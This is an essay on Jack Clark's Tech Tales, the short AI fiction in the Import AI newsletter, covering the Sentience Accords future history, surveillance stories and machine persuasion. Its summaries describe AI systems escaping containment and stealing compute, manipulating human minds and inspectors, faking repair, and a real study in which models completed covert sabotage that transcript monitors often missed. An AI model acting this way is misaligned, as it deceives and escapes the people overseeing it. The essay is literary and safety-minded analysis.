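# Jack Clark's "Tech Tales": the short fiction in the Import AI newsletter

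## Who writes the stories and how one is built

Tech Tales are very short science-fiction stories about artificial intelligence. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, writes them for Import AI, the AI research newsletter he has published since 2016. Most issues end with one. The story in *Import AI 482*, for instance, is a memoir dated 2033. Its narrator walks through an enormous building that people and machines built to help human scientists understand a machine's invention. The news items above it cover Huawei chips, drone detection and a national laboratory's test of AI scientists.

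### Jack Clark and Import AI

Clark was born in Brighton, England, in 1988 and read English literature and creative writing at the University of East Anglia. He then became a technology reporter and was, by his own account, the world's only distributed-systems reporter, at The Register, and later its only neural-network reporter, at Bloomberg. In 2016 he left journalism to become strategy and communications director at OpenAI. He told his readers that the job was basically explaining AI to the world, and that he would keep writing the newsletter in his spare time. He later became OpenAI's policy director, left in 2020 and co-founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He was head of policy there and is now head of public benefit. Reason, a libertarian magazine that interviewed him in June 2026, introduced him as the head of the Anthropic Institute, the company's new forum on what AI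 does to society.

Clark's share of Anthropic has made him a billionaire, so he is hardly neutral about AI. He acknowledged this when he introduced the text of his October 2026 speech to the International Monetary Fund (IMF), calling himself a narrator of what is happening in AI, one of the people making it happen, and a translator between communities.

A typical item in Import AI summarises a research paper, with many quotations and numbers, and then has a paragraph headed "Why this matters" giving Clark's opinion. Clark says his larger aim is to make a fast-moving technical world "legible" to many people. He believes that if more people understand what is going on, society will build what it needs to stay stable. His motto for the newsletter is "Things will be weird. Be not afraid." Clark's website gives the readership as 70,000 people a week, but the same page still lists him as head of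 policy, so the figure may be old.

It is unclear how many of those people read to the end for the fiction. The programmer Simon Willison has tagged a dozen posts on his weblog with Clark's name, and the one from April 2025 quotes the newsletter's commentary rather than a Tech Tale. Even so, the quoted passage is a short comic scene satirizing a paper from Google DeepMind. Clark imagines the carmaker Ford publishing a paper on the long-term problem of the "car as an adversary" and explaining, when asked, that its cars might one day decide to run over crowds of people.

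### The parts of a tale

The date of the first Tech Tale is uncertain. Issue 32, from March 2017, has one. *Import AI Newsletter 39*, from April, has a story about two friends who visit each other by robot and headset, and by then Clark had ended at least eight issues in a row with a Tech Tale.

The story in issue 32 is written as a classified military file. A model city, first used to rehearse nuclear attacks, becomes a test site for hostile software. Over fifteen years its owners add hacking programs, a supercomputer, robots and automated factories. In 2033 two unidentified drones fly out of it. Within six minutes the military flattens the whole site, and the log ends with a search team that finds nothing.

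A tale from 2026 normally has four parts. A title appears under the heading "Tech Tales", though the stories of spring 2017 had no titles. Next, a frame in square brackets, usually a single line, gives a date or describes the document that the reader is supposed to be holding. The 2017 frames gave a year and a place, like a scene heading in a screenplay, such as "2022: A Funeral Home in the greater Boston area of Massachusetts". The recent ones look more like archive labels. One story is presented as a record from a captured site, and another as an interview by a visiting archivist. Such labels imply that someone is still around after the story's events to keep records.

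The stories are short, ranging from about 160 words to about 700 in issues 473 to 482. Many have hardly any plot or dialogue; a narrator describes an institution, a job or a type of machine, and the unease comes from the details.

The inspiration note comes last. An early version appeared in July 2017, in issue 52 of *Import AI*, under a story about an expensive machine in space that refuses to build anything except fractals. Clark listed "Technologies that inspired this story", among them Google's room of robot arms, automated theorem proving and about ten different game engines. The later wording is "Things that inspired this story", and Clark now credits novels (by Vernor Vinge, Iain M. Banks and Hermann Hesse) and an essay by Walter Benjamin alongside the research.

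Clark sometimes adds an argument. "Context Windows", in *Import AI 467*, is the monologue of an AI system that knows it will end when its context window, the limited amount of text it can take in before it has to start afresh, is full. In the note below the story, Clark points out that people covet what is fleeting and asks why AI systems would be any different.

Clark does not always follow this pattern. "Context Windows" has no bracketed frame, and the story in issue 476 has no "Tech Tales" heading. Every issue from 476 to 482 has a story except 477, which contains only the text of the IMF speech.

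### "Life as a beyond human form of sculpture"

The story in issue 480 is a little over 300 words long and shows all the parts at work. Its frame has no date, only the words "Description of a certain mode of AI system". The system in question is a therapist. It perceives each client as an embedding, which in machine learning is a long list of numbers standing for something, arranged so that things with similar meanings get similar numbers. Here the something is the content of a person's life. (Clark specifies a "t-SNE embedding". t-SNE is a technique for flattening such lists into a picture that people can look at, so it is a slightly odd choice for a machine that holds its clients in all their dimensions.)

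While advising a client, the therapist machine simulates how its advice might change that person's shape, and aims for shapes that seem more harmonious. It sees this as a kind of sculpture. It worries most about clients whose embeddings are tiny because they have experienced very little, and clients whose embeddings are full of concepts alien to nearly everyone else.

Halfway through, Clark introduces the meta-therapist, a machine whose clients are therapist machines. It examines the advice they give and the concepts they attend to, and tries to change their behaviour if it judges that they are doing more harm than healing. Its own mind is translucent so that outsiders can audit it.

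In the story, people audit the meta-therapist because adding another layer of machines to do it works badly. Extra machines tend to produce beautiful but abstract analysis. They write reports about the mind of a machine that is analysing other machines' reports about humans, and people can no longer follow any of it. Auditing has therefore become a human profession, in which thousands of people continuously study and criticise the meta-therapist's mind. Their small interventions affect the therapist machines and, through them, the human population.

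The inspiration note reads: "Therapy; oversight of automated systems; spies and double agents." The second item refers to what researchers call scalable oversight, the problem of how humans can supervise AI systems that do more work, or harder work, than humans can check. A common proposal is to have AI systems help check one another. Clark follows that proposal for one layer, then abandons it at the point where people can no longer follow what is happening.

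The spies are more puzzling, because the story has none. One plausible reading is that they are the auditors. The people who correct the meta-therapist belong to the same population that the therapist machines are reshaping, so the machines may have influenced how their own inspectors think. Clark doesn't say this. His tone stays calm, even admiring, and a reader could finish the story thinking the arrangement works rather well.

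### Why he writes them

Clark has explained only briefly why he writes the stories. His biography lists "writing science fiction stories in Import AI" as a hobby, along with hiking and talking to language models. He gave a more serious reason in issue 476, when he described a public conversation about fiction and AI with the novelist Robin Sloan. Technologists, Clark wrote, "criminally underrate the value of the arts" as a way to think coherently and carefully about what technology does to the world. He especially liked Sloan's idea that one could read the recent hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, as a play, because the hackers were AI agents that left behind a vast amount of dialogue, with themselves and with one another, leading up to dramatic events.

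On this account, fiction is a tool for thinking, and there is some evidence that Clark also uses it that way outside the stories. In issue 480 he covers a sensor glove from Meta that records how a hand moves and what it touches. He asks the reader to picture an AI system running on stolen computing power that pays people to wear the gloves, so that it can guide them through physical tasks and collect data as they work. He adds that he is not endorsing this future, but that he has begun to find it helpful to ask how an AI would use any given research paper. The Tech Tale in the next issue is about an escaped AI agent that lives on stolen computing power and secretly does favours for a small American town.

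The stories may also serve the newsletter's aim of making AI research understandable, since a character can make a technology vivid in a way a benchmark score can't. This is an inference, because Clark's stated argument for the arts is that they help people think clearly, and he makes it to technologists, the readers who least need the research explained.

### What a story can be checked against

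Readers can easily read too much into fiction by someone in Clark's position. Five of the eight stories from issues 32 to 39 have dates that have now passed, but he did not offer them as predictions. To judge how much of a story he means, a reader needs evidence from outside it. The closest source is the inspiration note, which Clark writes in his own voice, followed by the news items in the same issue and his speeches.

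The news items are sometimes the better guide to a story's source, especially for the early stories, which had no notes. In issue 33 Clark reported on "generative compression", which shrinks an image drastically and then rebuilds it, filling the gaps with what the software has learned about similar images. It made odd mistakes, such as leaving the heels off high-heeled shoes at 97-fold compression. In that issue's story, a bereaved child at a funeral home watches a video will that software has restored from a damaged file. The woman on the wall is "not quite your mother". The child has the restoration switched off and is left with a wall of fuzzy pixels and a crackling voice. The link to the news item is certain here, because the narrator mentions generative compression by name.

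The link is nearly as strong in issue 32. The last upgrade to the military test city gives it software that improves by evolution and can find extra goals for itself. Clark had discussed both techniques a few paragraphs earlier.

Other matches between a story and the news in the same issue could be coincidence. Issue 479 has an item on Genie 4, a Google model that generates simulated worlds, and a story about children who run simulated cities. In his note on the story, Clark credits the video game SimCity and novels by Banks and Hesse but doesn't mention Genie.

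This sort of check gives mixed results for "Life as a beyond human form of sculpture". None of the news items in issue 480 concerns therapy, but the first is about an AI system that proved a conjecture in quantum computing. Clark comments that automated researchers are now producing results that humans then have to work to understand. In the IMF speech, he asked how much people need to understand of what AI systems do, and called this one of the choices humanity has to make. The unreadable reports in the story therefore reflect a worry he holds in earnest. The machine that sculpts its clients has no similar support, so it is safer to treat it as invention.

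### The shared future history

Many of the recent tales take place in the same future. Clark advertised issue 423 in August 2025 with the line "A story from the Sentience Accords universe", apparently expecting subscribers to know the setting by name.

The history starts from real events. The narrator of the story in issue 473 traces his profession back to the wave of mathematical results that AI systems produced in 2026, and quotes living mathematicians on how it felt. His profession is a branch of machine hermeneutics, the work of explaining to people the science that machines do. The Uplift, when AI transforms society, comes around 2028 to 2030. The Sentience Accords set rules for AI systems that may be conscious and for what machines may build and use. A system judged to be conscious has the formal status of Conscious Entity. These years are violent in places, with escaped agents and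 a war over a sealed mountain base. By the 2040s humanity has a Dyson swarm, a cloud of solar collectors around a star, and can spare some of its output for children's games.

| Issue | Title | Date in the frame | Shared terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 473 | The Work of Science in the Age of Mechanical Invention | 2032 | Sentience Accords, machine hermeneutics |
| 474 | In the blind mountain | 2034 | Uplift |
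| 475 | Into the darkness there will be light | 2030 | none |
| 476 | Never Meet The Sun Directly | 2029 | Uplift, Sentience Accords |
| 478 | The Magical Realism Robot Workshop for Sick Kids | 2035 | Uplift |
| 479 | City Race | 2040s | Uplift, Conscious Entity |
| 480 | Life as a beyond human form of sculpture | none | none |
| 481 | Small Town Silicon Hero | 2028–2030 | Uplift, Conscious Entity |
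| 482 | Machine architecture and the objectivity crisis of Machine Hermeneutics | 2033 | Sentience Accords, machine hermeneutics |

The dates in the stories don't quite agree. The Uplift runs from 2028 to 2030 in issue 481, but it is still going on in 2034 in issue 474 and is over by 2035 in issue 478. Clark seems to reuse the names from story to story but pick new years each time, so no single date is good evidence of when he expects anything to happen.

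## Stories about conscious machines and the laws made for them

The plainest account of the Sentience Accords is "Operationalization of the Sentience Accords", which Clark published in *Import AI 388* in 2024. It is a single paragraph of regulation, written as an extract from an implementation guide that a working group wrote in 2030, and has no characters or plot. The group must define five levels of "Consciousness", CL1 to CL5, each with its own tests, and a system's level determines who may release it.

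| Level | Release | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| CL1 and CL2 | Allowed, openly and at scale | None given |
| CL3 | Allowed after testing | A named safety authority tests the system before deployment |
| CL4 | Allowed after testing | The same kind of test, then continued monitoring of how people use the system and of its "System Welfare" |
| CL5 | Forbidden | Only a few government bodies and their private partners may study or run the system |

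The outcome depends on the tests, which Clark doesn't describe. Scientists have no agreed test for machine consciousness, so the working group may be grading something it can't measure.

The levels mainly grade hazard, and the system's own welfare comes in only at CL4. A CL3 system, presumably somewhat conscious, gets a safety test and nothing for its own benefit. At CL5, where a machine's claim to consideration ought to be strongest, the government takes custody of it, and it is unclear from the extract whether anyone there checks on its welfare. The scheme would also give companies a commercial reason to train away whatever the tests detect.

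In his inspiration note, Clark lists moral patienthood (the standing of a being whose interests count morally) and his dreams of "windowless rooms and coffee in styrofoam cups" in which people work out policy. The issue's lead news item may be another source. It covers Intelligence Rising, a game in which players run competing AI developers. After 43 games over four years, its organisers concluded that good outcomes almost always need coordination between rivals, and eventually treaties with strict verification. Clark said the games matched his experience at OpenAI and Anthropic. The Accords look like a treaty of that kind, with an appendix naming the safety authorities of the G20 countries.

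The origin of the Accords is less clear. In *Import AI 447*, Clark printed a poem supposedly written by AI agents from the winning and losing sides of a war during the Uplift, and he named the Accords among its inspirations. A more unsettling story in issue 443 is narrated by an analyst, who describes machine-written essays on subjects such as the history of elevator design. People found the essays unremarkable, but machines that read them behaved differently afterward. The analyst's colleagues later discover that such material seems to have influenced the spread of "the early sentience accords ideas". Clark mentions this only briefly, but it means that machines may have helped bring about the law that governs them.

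### When a tool becomes an entity

The stories of 2026 sort machines into broader categories. People may use a Near Conscious Entity (NCE) as a tool, while a full Conscious Entity has privacy rights. "You Will Know It By Its Signs" (Clark, 2026, in *Import AI 470*) is about machines crossing from one status to the other.

The narrator studies machine civilisations, using a fleet of NCEs to do the reading. A client pays an outrageous fee for a study of advances in machine sentience. One morning half the fleet is gone. An Overseer system explains that several of the NCEs now count as Conscious Entities and that it has moved them into escrow, a holding environment, for further analysis. According to their logs, each machine found obscure machine research on consciousness and then, following standard procedure, opened a conversation with the machines doing the research. The logs stop there because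 the law protects the private conversations of Conscious Entities.

Everyone had thought the change impossible because NCEs had too little storage and "too little mindspace". It was also illegal, since the Accords limit the size and growth rate of the Conscious Entity population, as well as how fast machines may advance beyond human abilities. Under the privacy rule, anyone enforcing the population limit now can't see the evidence they would need. The limit also seems hard to enforce if a conversation is enough to make a machine conscious.

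A duller explanation is that the NCEs only learned how to look conscious, perhaps from the machines they met. The Overseer mentions that its classifiers are tuned to rule out false negatives, meaning that they should never mistake a conscious machine for an unconscious one. Such tuning usually makes the opposite error more common. Clark doesn't say which explanation is right. In either case, the NCEs' conduct has no bearing on what happens to them. They did the job the narrator gave them, and their new status brought them both privacy and confinement.

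In a factual item in the same issue, Clark summarises *AIs are not people*, an essay by the AI researcher Taylor Belrose, who argues that no program can ever be conscious and that treating some AI systems as people would start a slide towards replacing humanity. Part of the argument concerns privacy. Anyone with access to a program can freeze it and pick it apart, replay its experiences, or describe its state perfectly, whereas human consciousness seems to allow none of this. In Clark's story, the law gives machines this privacy, and the narrator can read their logs only up to the moment of reclassification.

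Clark writes that he feels "deeply confused" about AI consciousness and AI rights, and that he can't currently judge whether Belrose is right. He expects thinking about such questions to become a job or pastime for millions of people.

### Custody and repair

Clark mentions other clauses of the Accords in passing. The story in *Import AI 473* is a "voluntary" interview that the Accords nevertheless mandate. In the previous issue's story, "The thousand and one faces of repair", Conscious Entities that cause significant damage go into escrow temporarily, and both humans and machines look for what went wrong. If the two sides agree on the cause, they develop and apply a fix, with no mention of punishment.

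At first people can do their share with today's AI research tools. They study the activity of a network's artificial neurons, read a model's written reasoning, or disable parts of a mind and run it again to see what changes. Then the machines begin to build themselves and increasingly stop reasoning in human language. They invent instruments for examining one another and offer them to the humans. Clark compares this to giving dolphins game controllers.

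The solution is for the damaged machine to turn itself into a story that a person can enter. A specialist may spend weeks walking through a wasteland or searching for a lost lover, sometimes with another machine as a guide. A flower growing through asphalt represents a self that has overcome a poisoned training run. A woman who won't look away represents the machine's love for each human it talks to, and its fear that the conversation will end and its context window will go blank. (The narrator of "Context Windows", in issue 467, faces the same end.) To show that they have understood, the humans must tell a story in return. If their story works, the flowers spread and the woman looks away.

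This is the gentlest institution in the group, but it has a weakness that Clark doesn't address. The humans start by examining the machine but end up depending on its response to learn whether they have understood it, so a machine that wanted to leave escrow unrepaired could just pretend to be healed.

Two stories from early 2026 are set inside AI developers, and neither mentions the Accords. "The Shadow of the Creator", in issue 441, is a report from about 2029 on a model series called Berlin. The developer had removed references to its staff and the project from the training data, but investigators find a feature (a pattern of internal activity that stands for a concept) that responds specifically to the staff and the project. The model built it from at most 200,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of stray comments in its training environments. The investigators recommend quarantine because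 the model has physical abilities, and counselling for the employees whose names activated the feature most strongly.

The other, in issue 444, is "The Model Wants To Eat Earth But Besides That It Is Chill", written as a cheerful internal post from spring 2027. A new model does better than its predecessors on every alignment test, yet it keeps returning to the idea of harvesting the Earth for its mass. Physicists conclude that it has no plausible way to do this. When staff show the model the best available plans, they see activity that seems to correspond to "disappointment" and "sadness". The company launches the model on schedule, with probes to watch for the wish and a plan to work on it in the next training run.

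So customers get the model with the monstrous ambition, while the model that has only recognised its makers goes into quarantine. In both cases the staff ask what the machine could do and treat its possible sadness as an engineering detail. Clark says in his note on the second story that the odd poetry of real posts about new models inspired it. He has also considered confinement from the machines' side, billing issue 427, in September 2025, with the question "Will future AIs rescue other AIs from captivity?"

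### Digital Cornbread

The confined machine in "Small Town Silicon Hero", from issue 481, is much easier to like. Somebody signing as Digital Cornbread fixes a pothole on Benson Road and announces it with a note in Comic Sans at the corner store, then sends $3,000 to a business with a smashed window. The favours continue for months, and townspeople guess that they come from a shy rich person or a group of fathers playing at superheroes.

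Digital Cornbread turns out to be a Conscious Entity that escaped containment. It runs on stolen computing power and funds itself with cryptocurrency from hacks. Forensic accountants find that it spent half its money on the town and half on maintaining and upgrading itself. The story ends with the machine in "sequestration", regularly asking its minders whether it may write positive messages to whoever is mayor.

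The money Digital Cornbread took in the hacks belonged to people who never appear in the story, and a human who robbed strangers and gave half the proceeds to a good cause would also expect to be arrested. It is harder to say what should happen after the arrest. Clark doesn't say whether the authorities hold Digital Cornbread for the thefts or for the escape, or whether they will ever release it. Under the repair rule of issue 472, examiners would look for a cause and fix it. They might find that the hacking and the devotion to the town came from the same fault, and that repairing it would remove both.

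In this story, a machine can be legally recognized as a Conscious Entity and still be locked up, since one is said to have "escaped containment."

Another item in the same issue shows that good conduct is also weaker evidence than it appears. Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, gave frontier models an ordinary task in training a successor model, along with a covert harmful one. The models achieved the covert aim in 48 per cent of 374 attack runs. Monitors that read the transcripts caught only 56 to 81 per cent of those successes at a setting that raised few false alarms. The researchers had assigned the covert tasks, so the experiment measured ability rather than character. Even so, it shows how a machine can do visible work well while doing something else out of sight, much as the people of the town saw the pothole but couldn't see the half of the money that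 went on upgrades.

The authorities in these stories judge a machine mostly by what it could do if they were wrong about it. That is a defensible way to decide whether to confine a dangerous machine, but it doesn't settle what they owe the machine once it is confined. Both its conduct and its consciousness ought to affect what they owe it. Letting Digital Cornbread write to the mayor, with someone reading the letters first, would take little effort and pose little risk.

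### Clark's commentary on rights

A year before these 2026 stories, Clark discussed in *Import AI 421* a case for machine rights that hardly depended on consciousness. *AI Rights for Human Flourishing*, a paper by researchers at the University of Hong Kong and the University of Houston Law Center, argued that without such rights the coming economy would run on "unfree AGI labor". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means autonomous systems that compete with people across a broad range of tasks. The paper proposed that these systems should be able to make contracts, own property and bring basic claims for harm, much as corporations can.

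Their reasons were practical. A system that can keep what it earns has a reason to work hard and innovate. If it can sign a contract, it can commit to an agreement, so people can cooperate with it safely. A system with no legal standing can't keep earnings or sign contracts, and the researchers expected it to defy the law carelessly. They also thought human wages could stay high as long as demand for the most valuable work exceeded the supply of AGI labour, because it would be wasteful to use an AGI for less valuable jobs, even those it could do better than a person. Companies would lose the incentive to build systems they didn't own, so the researchers suggested letting them collect a share of each system's income, as some coding bootcamps do with their graduates.

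Digital Cornbread makes a good illustration of the argument. An agent that could lawfully earn and own money would have had no need to steal it, and could have paid a road crew openly. Anyone it did harm could have sued it. (The stories aren't consistent about this. In issue 470 machine-run corporations pay for research, so some machines evidently do have money of their own.)

The researchers would withhold other rights. They would deny AGI systems weapons, restrict their ownership of things people depend on, such as farmland, and limit their role in politics. They would allow reproduction only with extreme care, if at all, and would require more transparency than the law asks of people. The Accords also restrict reproduction, by capping the number of Conscious Entities. The Accords and the researchers differ on privacy, and the crisis in "You Will Know It By Its Signs" shows what the researchers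 feared. The overlap may be deliberate, because Clark refers back to the paper in the same issue as that story.

In 2025 Clark enthusiastically called the paper's provocative ideas necessary for avoiding "technofeudalism", in which a tiny group of people with supercomputers takes over the economy through AI systems that nobody can govern. His support is striking because he co-founded Anthropic, and the plan would turn the company's products into independent earners. It is consistent with the confusion he admitted to a year later, since someone can want machines to have property rights for the sake of safety without knowing whether they feel anything. Corporations can already sign leases without anyone having to decide whether they are conscious. Yet in his fiction Clark ties legal status to consciousness, the question he finds most confusing, and makes little use of the practical argument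 for rights.

### The duty to explain

The Accords regulate what machines may use as well as how people may treat them. In "Machine architecture and the objectivity crisis of Machine Hermeneutics", the memoir in issue 482, machines may not use a new machine-made idea or piece of equipment until humans can fully explain it. The narrator calls this "conceptual verification". In the early years it only delayed the machines, which could go ahead once people had studied a discovery and written an explanation.

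Understanding the machines' discoveries takes more and more effort because the discoveries build on one another. A machine has an idea, uses it to design new experimental equipment, and with that equipment discovers something else. The humans must understand each step and then how all the steps fit together. By the 2030s the highest achievement in science is writing an elegant explanation of what the machines have found, rather than making a breakthrough or directing AI systems towards one.

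Issue 473, nine issues earlier, has a first version of this profession, without the ban. Its narrator looks for references in machine science that lead back to human work. He gathers the surviving human experts in wood-panelled rooms and tries to string "a rope of knowledge" from the last human discoveries to the new ones. The ropes grow more tenuous with each discovery. He compares the work to archaeology by time travellers, who must work out which parts of a gleaming machine city rest on human foundations.

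By issue 482 ropes are no longer enough, and the profession has turned to "didactic architecture", in which humans and machines construct spaces that teach a concept through the body. The narrator has played an electron in a transistor, and a qubit (the basic unit of a quantum computer) inside a nauseatingly rolling sphere. He once walked six miles through corridors modelled on a fusion reactor, where wind replaced the magnets and pushed him to the centre of the path. Specialists who use these buildings reach an explanation measurably faster, but specialists now compete to construct ever more complicated ones. The latest, for an invention called the Upgrade Device, is the largest yet.

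In his inspiration note, Clark writes that this year's machine-written mathematics papers made him realise that people may spend tens or hundreds of times longer understanding such work than the machines spent producing it. The quantum computing conjecture from issue 480 is one example. It had been open since 2008, and the AI system completed a proof on the third day of its run. Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, accepted it.

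The use of Lean suggests an objection to the rule in the story. If a computer can confirm that a result is correct, people could let machines use it at once and study it later. That seems reasonable for a theorem, but a proof that a device works as designed doesn't show that using it is wise, and people who don't understand the device are in a poor position to refuse it. The rule therefore gives humans a real veto, but leaves useful inventions idle while they study. Economists have begun to describe a similar problem. *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, which Clark covered in issue 447, compares the rapidly falling cost of automating work with the cost of verifying it, which human biology keeps high.

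The veto is useful only if the people who hold it can judge independently, and at the end of the memoir the narrator starts to doubt that they can. The investigators spend their days in the passages of the huge building and eat a spartan dinner together at night, whispering although no one has asked them to. They begin to feel that the building is teaching them about both the Upgrade Device and the minds behind it. The narrator thinks they may be learning to think and behave like the machines. This is presumably the "objectivity crisis" of the title, a phrase Clark never explains. In issue 473, the crisis had appeared only in a dream, in which angels with hands made of stars reached into the narrator's brain and left ideas for him to decode.

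Nobody in the memoir proves the suspicion right, and anyone who studies a foreign way of thinking long enough will pick up some of its habits. But machines helped construct the building, and the people inside it have to decide whether machines may use the device. The memoir opens with Winston Churchill's line "We shape our buildings; thereafter they shape us", which the narrator credits to a "human politician", and the word "human" suggests that the narrator isn't writing only for people.

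## Stories about surveillance and machines that change minds

The investigators in that memoir suspect that a building is changing how they think. Clark's first stories were about simpler worries. Of the ten in issues 20 to 29, published between December 2016 and February 2017, four have machines that film, track or listen to people, and only two have software that tries to win people's trust.

### Watching Beijing

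The surveillance story in *Issue 21* (Clark, 2016) has no title. It appeared under the heading "Tech Micro Tales", which replaced "Crazy&Weird" that week and became "Tech Tales" in the next issue.

Clark sets the story in Beijing in 2022. A government programme called Unified City has connected thousands of municipal systems, so one mass of software receives data from road sensors, fleets of drones and tens of thousands of cameras. On a rare day without smog, some people start to run, and crowds pour out of four subway stations. The software can't tell whether it is looking at a disaster, an attack or joy. It diverts police cars, puts ambulances on alert and locks down government buildings. Then the drones find the cause, a pop star who has begun a surprise concert. The star had tweeted the location as a riddle in emojis, and the few fans who solved it told their friends. The system tells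 its security services to stand down and fines the star's management company. It spends the next few hours trying and failing to solve the riddle, and assumes that one day it will be smart enough to do so.

The likely source is a news item in the same issue about DeepGlint, a Chinese startup. Its software could follow more than 40 people at once and flag anyone who started running, stayed too long in one spot or stood "abnormally close" to someone else. Like DeepGlint's software, Clark's fictional system can detect that people are running but can't determine why.

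Clark (2017), in *Issue 29*, set another untitled story in Beijing, at an embassy in 2025. Before dawn, a flock of drones drops thousands of tiny chips on the building. The staff try to remove them with vacuum cleaners and tiny mops, but more keep falling, and eventually people resign themselves to it. Certain phrases turn on each chip's microphone, and the chip then waits, using almost no power, for government drones to fly over and collect the data. Some chips have plastic barbs that catch on a shoe or a trouser leg, so visitors carry even the indoor ones back out to the drones. People call the chips State Dust. Each chip records little, but a machine can combine the recordings into a picture of a whole city or country, which no human analyst could do.

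The newsletter's news items help explain these stories too. In one, researchers at the University of Michigan and a spinout company had built a 7.1-square-millimetre neural-network chip that ran on 288 microwatts. Clark remarked that people might one day find fragments of such processors in their shoes after a walk on the beach.

Both stories take place in Beijing, though drones collect State Dust in every developed country. In both, the machines monitor what people are doing but, apart from the fine, do nothing to change it.

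### From marketing to faith

In the stories of that winter, persuasion is a job that people do with the help of machines. In issue 25, Clark describes a marketer in a Baltic café who has spent years building a fake internet celebrity. He is about to have the celebrity recommend SideKik, an app that supposedly lets the star control a little of each fan's online identity. The app will actually hand the fans' accounts to the marketer's AI systems, which will gather data from the fans' followers and create fake trends.

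The story in issue 28, set the year before an election, is about spambots that learn from every conversation they have. Its narrator thinks anyone who has argued with a stranger online for a year will probably click on a link the stranger posts. The narrator's job is to track down the people who control the bots, but lately nobody seems to be controlling them.

Over the following decade, Clark's stories changed more in who wants the persuading done than in whether the machines watch or persuade. The marketer has a product to promote, and the spambots at least started out with human owners. In "Micro Religions", published in *Import AI 299* in 2022, nobody seems to have ordered the persuasion.

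The story is one paragraph long. Recommender systems, the software that decides what an app shows each user, have learned how much people value community. They start steering users across apps into smaller and smaller groups, first around shoes, watches and hobbies, then around religion. They push people towards the narrowest existing versions of each faith, though Clark's example, traditional Catholics versus Mormons, is fairly broad. When they run out of these, they combine with systems that generate text and images to invent new belief structures, each with its own look and merchandise. People, especially the young, begin to identify with these faiths. Conflict builds between the faiths until "The Events", which Clark never explains, avert a war.

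Clark also doesn't say why the systems do this. The most likely reason is sales, since his inspiration note mentions large-scale advertising systems and the combination of recommendation engines with generative models. A recommender alone can only match people with groups and goods that already exist. With a generative model, it can keep creating new ones, and followers of a newly invented faith would have only one place to buy its clothes.

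On this reading, belief is useful to the recommenders only because it keeps people in a group that buys things. This makes the story more plausible than one about scheming machines, because it needs only two kinds of software that already existed in 2022 and a commercial reason to connect them. The narrator looks back on the period with some affection. A few of the beliefs were very strange and complicated, and people remember the time as special as well as frightening.

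### Concepts that only machines notice

By 2026 Clark could watch machines influence one another on a real website called Moltbook. It is a social network for AI agents, which are programs that can take many actions without a person directing each one. Moltbook builds on OpenClaw, software that gives an agent access to everything on its user's computer. In an essay accompanying the Tech Tale in *Import AI 443*, Clark describes what he found on the site on 1 February. Agents were speculating about whether to treat Claude as a god and describing how it feels to change identity when somebody replaces the model they run on. He also found cryptocurrency scams. He compares reading Moltbook to reading Reddit if 90 per cent of the posters were aliens pretending to be human.

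Moltbook had tens of thousands of agents, while earlier demonstrations had usually involved tens or perhaps hundreds. Clark calls it a "wright brothers demo", and most of his essay is about what might follow. Any agent can read and write on the site, so he asks how agents might use it to influence newcomers that arrive as blank slates, and what would happen if a developer trained future systems on the whole site. He expects large parts of the internet to feel like a room where a hundred thousand aliens are deep in conversation, referring to concepts that people don't share. He then directs readers to the issue's Tech Tale.

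"Playing acausal games against the enemy", the analyst's report that mentions the origin of the Sentience Accords, gives a history of machine persuasion. An agent assigned to produce science-fiction adventures also writes long essays telling other agents that such adventures are the best thing to produce. Some of them agree, and the internet starts to have "media weather", sudden flurries of one kind of content. People then build especially persuasive agents and get merchandise companies ready to profit from the next flurry. Propagandists and terrorists join in. Developers respond by training their models to resist persuasion and by using huge amounts of computing power to filter manipulative writing out of their training data.

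The filters fail against the "alien concept attack", the analyst's name for the dull essays on elevator design and similar subjects. The essays affect machines through the way they frame certain concepts, without arguing for any particular kind of content. Some machines that read them start checking in with other AI systems more or less often than before, and some develop odd habits with online storage sites.

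Both the essay and the story describe machines exchanging concepts that people can't perceive, but the essay is more hopeful. Clark thinks people will build translation agents to keep such conversations understandable, and will send them in as emissaries. The story suggests two ways this could go wrong. A translator could summarize an essay on elevator design with perfect accuracy but miss its effect on machines. The translator would also have to read that essay, so it might be changed too. Clark anticipates the second problem when he writes that people will have to work incredibly hard to be confident that their emissaries remain theirs, since the emissaries will be talking to "their true peers".

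Moltbook itself is weak evidence for any of this, since one would expect models that learned to write from the internet to produce agents that talk strangely about gods and identities. The story begins when the strange talk stops and the posts look boring.

### "Never Meet The Sun Directly"

"Never Meet The Sun Directly", in issue 476, is set in 2029, around the Uplift, when it has become dangerous for humans to talk directly to the most powerful machines. People call the problem Exposure Drift or Mind Hacking, among other names. A conversation may sound normal to an outside observer, because its poison works only on the person taking part. Afterwards, some people transfer money to machine corporations. Others weep, end their marriages or start affairs, "for purposes initially unknown". That nasty phrase implies that somebody later discovered the purpose of the affairs, but Clark doesn't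 say what it was.

Clark gives "adversarial examples for human brains" as one source for the story. In machine learning, an adversarial example is an input altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make a neural network make a mistake. For example, changing a few pixels can cause an image classifier to misidentify an object. In the story, a machine has found inputs that work on a person in a similar way.

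The first safeguard is to let humans talk to the machines only in groups, but sometimes the whole group goes mad. The second is to limit the length of conversations, but even short ones sometimes produce strange reactions, and if they are too short, nobody learns anything useful. Any such limit has this problem, because a conversation long enough for the machine to give a helpful answer also gives it a chance to influence the listener.

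People then turn to proxies. Anyone who wants to consult a superintelligence must keep a diary for a year, writing at least 500 words a day. In the story, the resulting text of more than 180,000 words is enough to give a model the person's manners and curiosity. The person tells this copy what to find out and sends it in. At first the superintelligence realises within two or three turns that it is talking to another AI system, and often lapses into a shorthand that makes the exchange strange. Copies built from more data go undetected for longer, so people write longer diaries, then record themselves all day and transcribe the recordings, until they are continually exposing their lives to some device. They carry microphones everywhere as a safety measure, whereas the staff in the embassy story tried to sweep them out of the building.

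Clark had written about copies like these in 2022, when issue 298 covered a paper on "mimetic models", which learn from one person's data to simulate how that person would behave. Such a model might answer someone's email or stand in for an opponent before a debate. Clark doubted that the world was ready for digital clones on demand. In that issue's story, "The Immemorial Now", a mourner builds a copy of a dead woman from old videos, photographs and anecdotes, and lets themselves forget that it isn't real. Unlike the copy in 2029, which has to fool a machine, this one fools the person who built it.

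Clark doesn't explain how a copy's findings get back to the person who sent it, which leaves a hole in the scheme. If that person reads a transcript, they read words that the superintelligence chose for a very close imitation of them. The closer the imitation, the more likely the poison is to work on the original too, so better proxies would hide better but protect people less. Perhaps somebody else reads the transcripts first, but that reader would then face the same problem.

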